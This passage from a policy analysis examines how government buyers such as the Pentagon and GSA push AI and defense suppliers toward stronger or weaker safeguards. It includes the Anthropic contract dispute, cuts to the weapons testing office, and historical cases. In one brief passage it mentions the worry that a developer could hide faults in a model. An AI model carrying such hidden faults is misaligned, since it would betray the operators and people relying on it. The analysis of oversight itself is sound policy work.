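On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended contractor support within seven days and left it with 15 military staff.

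In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. He gave a broader reason in a November speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If a new weapon works, soldiers waiting for it can die because of an extra year of testing, but this argument is weaker if the Pentagon doesn't know whether the weapon works.

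By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts, but unevenly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that cyber testing had nine of its former ten posts, while land warfare, which covers vehicles like the Bradley, had five of its former 19.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, so the cuts don't explain the whole decline. Even with the shorter list, programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, some outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to some test data for about two months. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts, and it said the reorganization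 had streamlined some processes.

The office already had limited authority over newer programs. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, which the law does not explicitly place under the office's oversight. Staff feared that the military services could use this route to avoid required tests.

### How Congress responded

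Congress did not restore the lost posts, but its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report on the reorganization's effects, due within 60 days of a spending law's enactment, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. In their August letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting the funding requirement.

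The Pentagon had already removed the office's annual reports from the office's public website in the summer of 2026, including reports that had been available for years. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This danger is plausible, and it resembles Anthropic's argument that AI makes scattered records about Americans more revealing. But the reports were unclassified, and foreign governments had had years to copy them. In mid-August the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the website and only the links were gone, and it published its own links.

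The 1983 law required the director to tell Congress the truth about weapons, but it left the defense secretary considerable power over the director's staff and budget.

### Who tests military AI

The office's role in testing AI is unclear. The 2025 reorganization abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office still oversees major weapons that contain AI, but there is no public evidence that it has independently tested the language models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

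The Pentagon's operational testing office may not have to test AI models. The law covers programs above certain cost thresholds and any others that the office's director or the defense secretary designates as major, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies were worth at most $200 million each, which is small for a major weapons program. The director could designate AI models anyway, but would then need people who know how to test them.

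Under its 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon tells officials not to accept suppliers' limits on lawful uses, which has increased the need for independent tests. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also argued that a developer could build hidden faults into a model. An office independent of both the supplier and the unit using the model would be well placed to look for such faults.

The Bradley dispute suggests how to design such tests. A full-up test of an AI model would use the version the military runs, connected to the same data and software, with the same filters and refusals. Someone other than the supplier or the program's managers would choose the tasks, and would include those most likely to end badly.

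The timing of live-fire tests would be harder to copy for AI. The live-fire law works because factories build a few vehicles before they build thousands, which gives Congress a natural point to require a test. The Pentagon can give a new AI model to every user on a network at once, and the supplier may replace it within months. To have the same effect, a law on AI testing would need to require tests before the first deployment and again after each major update.

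## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In some of these nine cases a government buyer raised its suppliers' standards, and in others it lowered them. Four of the cases concern AI and five are older.

| Case | What the buyer wanted | Lever | Supplier's outside sales | Who bore the harm if safety failed | Could anyone check compliance? | Who could overrule the buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
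| Pentagon and Anthropic | Any lawful use | Exclusion, threat of compulsion | Very large | People the military watches or attacks | Contract terms yes, actual use hardly | Courts, Congress | Anthropic kept two prohibitions and lost Pentagon work |
| Pentagon and Google, OpenAI, xAI | Any lawful use | New contracts, Anthropic's example | Very large, but xAI's owner relies on government work | The same people | Contract terms partly, actual use hardly | Courts, Congress | All accepted; OpenAI tightened one limit |
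| GSA's AI clause | Neutral answers, fewer refusals, protected data | Standard contract terms | Large for the main developers | Agencies and the public | Partly, through agency tests | Courts, Congress | GSA dropped the bar on refusals |
| State and city AI disclosure | More information | Bid conditions, shared fact sheet | Varied | Residents | Poorly, since suppliers write the answers | Legislatures, city councils | Suppliers explained purposes better than performance |
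| Navy submarines | Watertight hulls, ability to surface | Specifications, certification | Almost none | Navy crews | Yes, though one laboratory lied for 32 years | The Navy's own technical authority, Congress | Standards rose |
| NASA and Thiokol | A launch on schedule | Disapproval, during contract talks | None for shuttle motors | Astronauts | Not for cold seals that night | Congress, but only afterward | Thiokol withdrew its objection; seven people died |
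| Contractors' hiring | Fair hiring, active recruitment | Contract condition, threat of a ban | Large for many firms | Workers and applicants | Yes, by counting | Courts, Congress | Modest gains that outlasted contracts |
| Defense ethics programs | Honest suppliers | Contract bans, leniency for reformers | Small for specialized firms | Taxpayers and troops | Programs yes, honesty poorly | Courts, Congress | Programs spread; effect on fraud unknown |
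| Bradley tests | A vehicle in production | The Army's control of the tests | Little for this vehicle | Soldiers | Yes, by firing at loaded vehicles | Congress | Congress required tests; the Army moved the ammunition |

These cases are a biased sample because disasters and lawsuits leave public records, while a supplier that quietly drops a safeguard, or adds one to please a customer, usually doesn't. Comparing them is useful for finding where a theory fails, but not for estimating how often government purchasing makes suppliers safer.

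### Theories of regulation by contract

The legal scholar Christopher McCrudden takes the most favorable view of attaching social aims to government contracts, which he calls "linkage" in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (2004). Linkage was already popular in the 19th century, when governments in Europe and North America used it to address labor standards and unemployment. McCrudden's *Buying Social Justice* (2007) argues that linkage is an "entirely legitimate" and efficient way to pursue social justice.

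The rules on contractors' hiring fit this view best. Firms could comply cheaply, Congress had already banned discrimination, and Miller found that the gains continued after contracts ended. But whoever controls the contracts can use linkage for their own goals. President Trump's order against racially discriminatory diversity programs is dated March 26, 2026, and officials issued new model text for the federal purchasing rules only 25 days later, on April 20, according to the health department's guidance to its contracting staff (HHS, 2026).

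Therefore, if Johnson's order was a proper use of purchasing power, disliking the Pentagon's aim is not enough reason to call its "any lawful use" rule improper. One possible reason to treat them differently is that Congress had already written Johnson's goal into law, but it has not decided how far AI may be used for surveillance or killing. The Pentagon can fairly reply that its rule leaves those decisions to Congress.

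In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) worry more about decisions that nobody notices. The design of software that learns from data settles policy questions, such as which errors matter most, and agencies that buy such software often leave its design to the seller. Wisconsin's courts used a commercial program to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Even after a defendant challenged the program up to the state's supreme court, the courts could not establish how it used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite an earlier study in which researchers asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six such programs. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development.

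*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes a similar case in New Orleans, where the public learned only in 2018 that the city's police had been using Palantir's software to decide where to send officers. Purchasing law does little to help residents, because it generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and stated reasons.

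The theory fits the blacked-out oversight terms in OpenAI's contract, but not the Anthropic dispute, which both sides conducted in newspapers and on social media. GSA's clause is the best test of the remedy. After the first round of comments, GSA removed the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block. The final clause also defines sensitive information about the government's use of AI in nearly the terms Jessica Tillipman proposed at a public session in July (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

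Public comment improved some terms later than others. GSA's first draft asked suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to keep their models neutral. The second draft dropped that qualifier and required neutrality, which would have made it riskier for suppliers to keep a safeguard on a politically sensitive subject. GSA softened the requirement only in the final version.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of public procurement law, doubts that public buyers can regulate AI at all. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he calls the British government's reliance on them a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible answer that is wrong. A purchasing office would have to discipline both the company selling an AI tool and the department that wants it, but Orla Lynskey points out in a review for Jotwell that the office normally works for that department. Where a government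 has no detailed standards of its own, buyers fall back on the industry's, which means suppliers end up setting their own rules.

The Bradley tests fit the first part of this criticism, because the Army wanted the vehicle and also controlled how hard the tests would be. The cities' fact sheets fit the second part. The submarine program fits neither. The Navy wrote its own standards and let engineers who were not responsible for the schedule refuse a manager's request. It also had its own specialists and decades of experience with one kind of product, which a city buying a chatbot lacks.

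In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon could threaten much of the company's business, yet it depended on Anthropic's knowledge of the model. A buyer in that position can be powerful enough to have a safeguard removed without knowing enough to judge its purpose. Sanchez-Graells concentrates on weak buyers and so overlooks this combination of power and dependence.

Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would approve technical standards and license public bodies' use of AI. The Pentagon's testing office is the closest American example, although it can't stop a purchase. Congress made that office independent, but a defense secretary could still cut its staff deeply. An AI authority would need protection for its staff and budget as well as formal independence.

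Tillipman accepts that contracts can contain sensible limits but thinks they are a poor substitute for law. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and the public has no part in writing them. Enforcement also comes late, because in a dispute under an ordinary federal contract the supplier typically has to keep working and seek money afterward. An "other transaction" has only whatever dispute procedure the parties wrote into it.

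A supplier's right to cancel doesn't solve the problem either, because the supplier can use it only after the conduct it objects to, and might not be able to even then. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

The submarine program is the hardest case for Tillipman's argument, since the Navy has imposed its safety rules through contracts for more than 60 years. But the Navy wanted those rules, so nobody had to enforce them against an unwilling buyer. Laws can also strengthen a dominant buyer. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a statute that Congress passed in 2018, eight years before the dispute. Replacing contracts with law would protect a safeguard only if the law limited what the buyer could do.

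### The case for purchase conditions

Officials can write and revise a purchase condition much faster than Congress can pass a law. The Navy created its submarine safety program within two months of losing Thresher. GSA took 227 days to get from a first draft to a clause in force, including two rounds of comments, and Will reported that contracting officers could use the clause before its official start date. Congress took 13 months to pass a law on contractor fraud after the Justice Department asked for tougher rules, even though the subject was fairly uncontroversial.

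Congress has been slower on military AI. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published in October, describes a bill that would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and nonbinding guidance for large AI contractors. Suppliers may replace their models several times while a bill goes through committee, so a statute that specified particular tests could be out of date by the time it took effect.

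Purchasing also lets officials ask questions about a product before they depend on it. In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor David Rubenstein proposes that agencies assess an AI tool's risks before seeking bids and base the request for bids on those risks. The order matters because agencies may judge bids only on the criteria they have announced. An agency that doesn't ask for outside audits can't prefer a bidder for offering them. Rubenstein admits that the extra step would slow purchases down, but he sees some delay as part of its purpose.

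The speed of contracting is a good reason to use contracts to settle technical details, but it helps whoever is in office. Defense Secretary Hegseth's memo gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and Trump took a day to revoke President Johnson's order on hiring by federal contractors, which had stood for 59 years.

A sensible division would leave the limits on government conduct to statutes and the details of testing to contracts. The Bradley dispute shows how hard it is to draw that line, because the seemingly technical choice of where testers should aim largely determined how safe the vehicle looked.

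### What explains the direction of the pressure?

Buyers ought to want safety when they would suffer from its absence. The Navy fits this explanation well, and so does the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, if each type of harm is considered separately. American troops may die if a model refuses a request in combat, but if it helps compile files on millions of Americans, the harm falls mostly on the people in those files. The Pentagon therefore had much more reason to worry about refusals than about surveillance. AFPI, the think tank that supported the government in court, stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

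Challenger fits the pattern worst. NASA's own astronauts were aboard and a disaster could halt its whole program, yet its managers, none of whom was going to fly, challenged the advice to wait. A delay was also certain to cause trouble, while an accident seemed unlikely. By contrast, designers and senior managers from the submarine builders routinely go on sea trials. Whether the people making the decision bear the harm seems to matter more than whether their organization does. Even that isn't always enough, since the Navy postponed Scorpion's safety inspections to get the submarine back to sea.

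Another explanation is that buyers can raise standards only where they can measure the result. The Navy could test a pipe joint and the Labor Department could count employees, but a government can't easily measure honesty. Sanchez-Graells similarly argues that "trustworthy" AI makes a poor contract term because there is no agreed way to measure it.

The Bradley case fits the pattern least well. The Army could have measured what happened when a shot reached the ammunition simply by firing at a loaded vehicle. It chose not to, because its managers had little to gain from the answer. A good measurement improves safety only if someone with power over the program wants the result.

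With AI, measurement may favor weaker safeguards, because refusals are easy to count. Suppose testers give two models the same 1,000 planning requests, of which 20 would lead to unlawful attacks. One model refuses only those 20, while the other refuses 20 lawful requests and helps with all the unlawful ones. Both have a refusal rate of 2 percent. To tell the models apart, a lawyer or an officer must judge each request, which is slower than counting refusals and easier to dispute. A contract that specifies "minimal refusal rates" rewards a supplier for removing any refusals, including refusals of unlawful requests.

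The safeguards that Anthropic defended were harder to check. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 email, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that the company's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A buyer can verify a warning about an unusual failure only if it has the tests that revealed the failure or can run better ones.

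Sales to other customers explain some of the remaining differences. Anthropic had enough other revenue to refuse the Pentagon, and suppliers with large commercial markets could object to GSA's draft without risking their survival. But a supplier that is able to refuse may not want to. Google had by far the largest outside sales of any supplier in the nine cases, and it still accepted the Pentagon's terms.

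The remaining factor is the influence of rivals. OpenAI, Google and xAI each accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, and each new agreement made Anthropic easier to replace. Morton Thiokol is the exception, because it reversed its advice within about half an hour even though any rival was years away from taking over its work.

A supplier's rivals and other customers affect how much power a buyer has over it, but not whether the buyer pushes for more safety or less. The Air Force could punish Boeing for dishonesty because Lockheed was able to fly many of the launches. Having more than one AI supplier gave the Pentagon the same freedom to push against safeguards. Sales to other customers can help a firm resist either a safety rule or a demand to drop one. Which way the buyer pushes depends more on whom its decision-makers expect to suffer and which results they have to answer for.

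Nine cases are too few to show how much each of the four explanations contributes. If each is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, so at least seven have no case. When the Navy succeeded in raising standards, for instance, it bore the harm itself, its requirement was measurable, and its suppliers had almost no other customers. That case alone can't show which of the three was necessary.

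### Ranking the checks on a buyer

The ranking below gives most weight to whether a check changed what happened, then to whether it survived new leaders, and least to speed.

| Rank | Check | Did it change an outcome? | How fast? | Did it survive a change of leadership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate technical authority | Probably, in the Navy | Before risky work goes ahead | Yes, with lapses |
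| 2 | Legislation | Yes: live-fire tests, contractor disclosure | Usually more than a year | Yes, though officials can weaken enforcement |
| 3 | Independent testing | Yes: it helped to expose the Bradley's faults | About two years | For four decades, until deep staff cuts in 2025 |
| 4 | Courts | Partly: they blocked the widest penalties on Anthropic | 27 days for those, 200 for the narrower exclusion | Too early to know |
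| 5 | Outside customers | Partly: they helped to win one stricter OpenAI term | Three days | Unclear; Google signed weaker terms two months later |
| 6 | Staff pressure | Yes at Google in 2018, no in 2026 | Months | No; Google dropped its pledge in 2025 |
| 7 | Joint supplier codes | No known case against a buyer's wishes | Months to adopt | Yes, since 1986 |

The Navy's technical authority ranks first because its engineers can reject a doubtful valve before it creates a risk, whereas a judge or a test director usually gets involved after the buyer has made its choice. The evidence that this authority works is indirect, because prevented accidents can't be investigated. Having the title of technical authority makes little difference if the safety staff get much of their funding from the programs they check, as at NASA.

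A technical authority belongs to the buyer, so it works best when the buyer's leaders want it to. Legislation and courts are more useful against a buyer that doesn't want to be checked. They are also linked to the other checks, since Congress created the testing office and Anthropic's outside sales paid for its lawsuits. The ranking also depends on the threat. A supplier facing a sudden ban would put courts first because it could lose its customers long before a new law passed.

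Staff pressure is the least predictable check. Google's employees won in 2018 but lost on a similar question in 2026, and OpenAI's employees had the help of customers who could easily leave. Employees at a firm with secret contracts and no consumer product would have much less influence.

The defense industry's ethics initiative has lasted 40 years, partly because its members promise to be honest with the government, and that rarely conflicts with what the government wants. A joint code in which AI companies refused certain military uses would be much harder to keep. The first firm to leave could take the others' business, and competitors who jointly refuse a customer's terms may also break antitrust law.

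### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of the older cases were about whether a product or supplier would perform as promised, such as whether a hull would keep out water or a motor would contain hot gas. Anthropic's concern about weapons is partly about performance too, but its objection to mass surveillance is not, since a model could pass every engineering test and still make surveillance more dangerous. The submarine program and the Challenger investigation cannot help decide whether a government should do something that its tools do well.

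The cases also differ in who is at risk. Sailors, astronauts and soldiers work for the buyer, which has to recruit them, pay them and answer to their families. The people a buyer watches or targets with an AI system usually have no part in the contract and may not know it exists.

Suppose a security ministry uses an AI model to pick out suspects. A filter that blocks poorly supported accusations costs the ministry $10 million a year in delays. It saves the ministry $4 million in wasted investigations and spares innocent people $30 million in lost jobs, legal fees and other harm. The filter's total benefits exceed its costs by $24 million, but the ministry would save $6 million of its own budget by switching it off. If a law made the ministry pay for half of the harm to innocent people, it would be $9 million better off keeping the filter on. The supplier's contract can't produce that result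 unless the ministry or the supplier chooses to protect people who aren't paying for the protection.

Of the older cases, only the hiring rules are mainly about protecting people outside the contract. They worked, to a modest degree, because officials could count those people and because workers could receive back pay when a firm broke the rules. An analyst on a classified network can reject or flag thousands of people without any of them finding out, and it is hard to see who would count them.

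The older buyers also learned a great deal from accidents. The losses of Thresher and Challenger were public, and investigators could examine wreckage, test similar parts and question witnesses. A wrong name on a target list leaves no wreckage to examine, and if a strike kills the wrong person, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model, the data or the officer who approved the target caused the mistake. Such a death may not lead to an inquiry and then a better standard, as the earlier disasters did.

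AI products also change too quickly for some of the older methods. The Navy can follow a valve from the factory to the end of a submarine's life, but an AI supplier may replace its model before an inspector has finished examining it.

The Pentagon's main reply to concerns about outsiders is that the law protects them and that voters can demand a better law. That answer is reasonable for Americans who know what their government is doing, but it is weaker for those who can't find out, and foreign civilians have no vote. The laws of war protect those civilians whatever the contract says, but in practice the military using the model is also the first to judge whether it has obeyed those laws.
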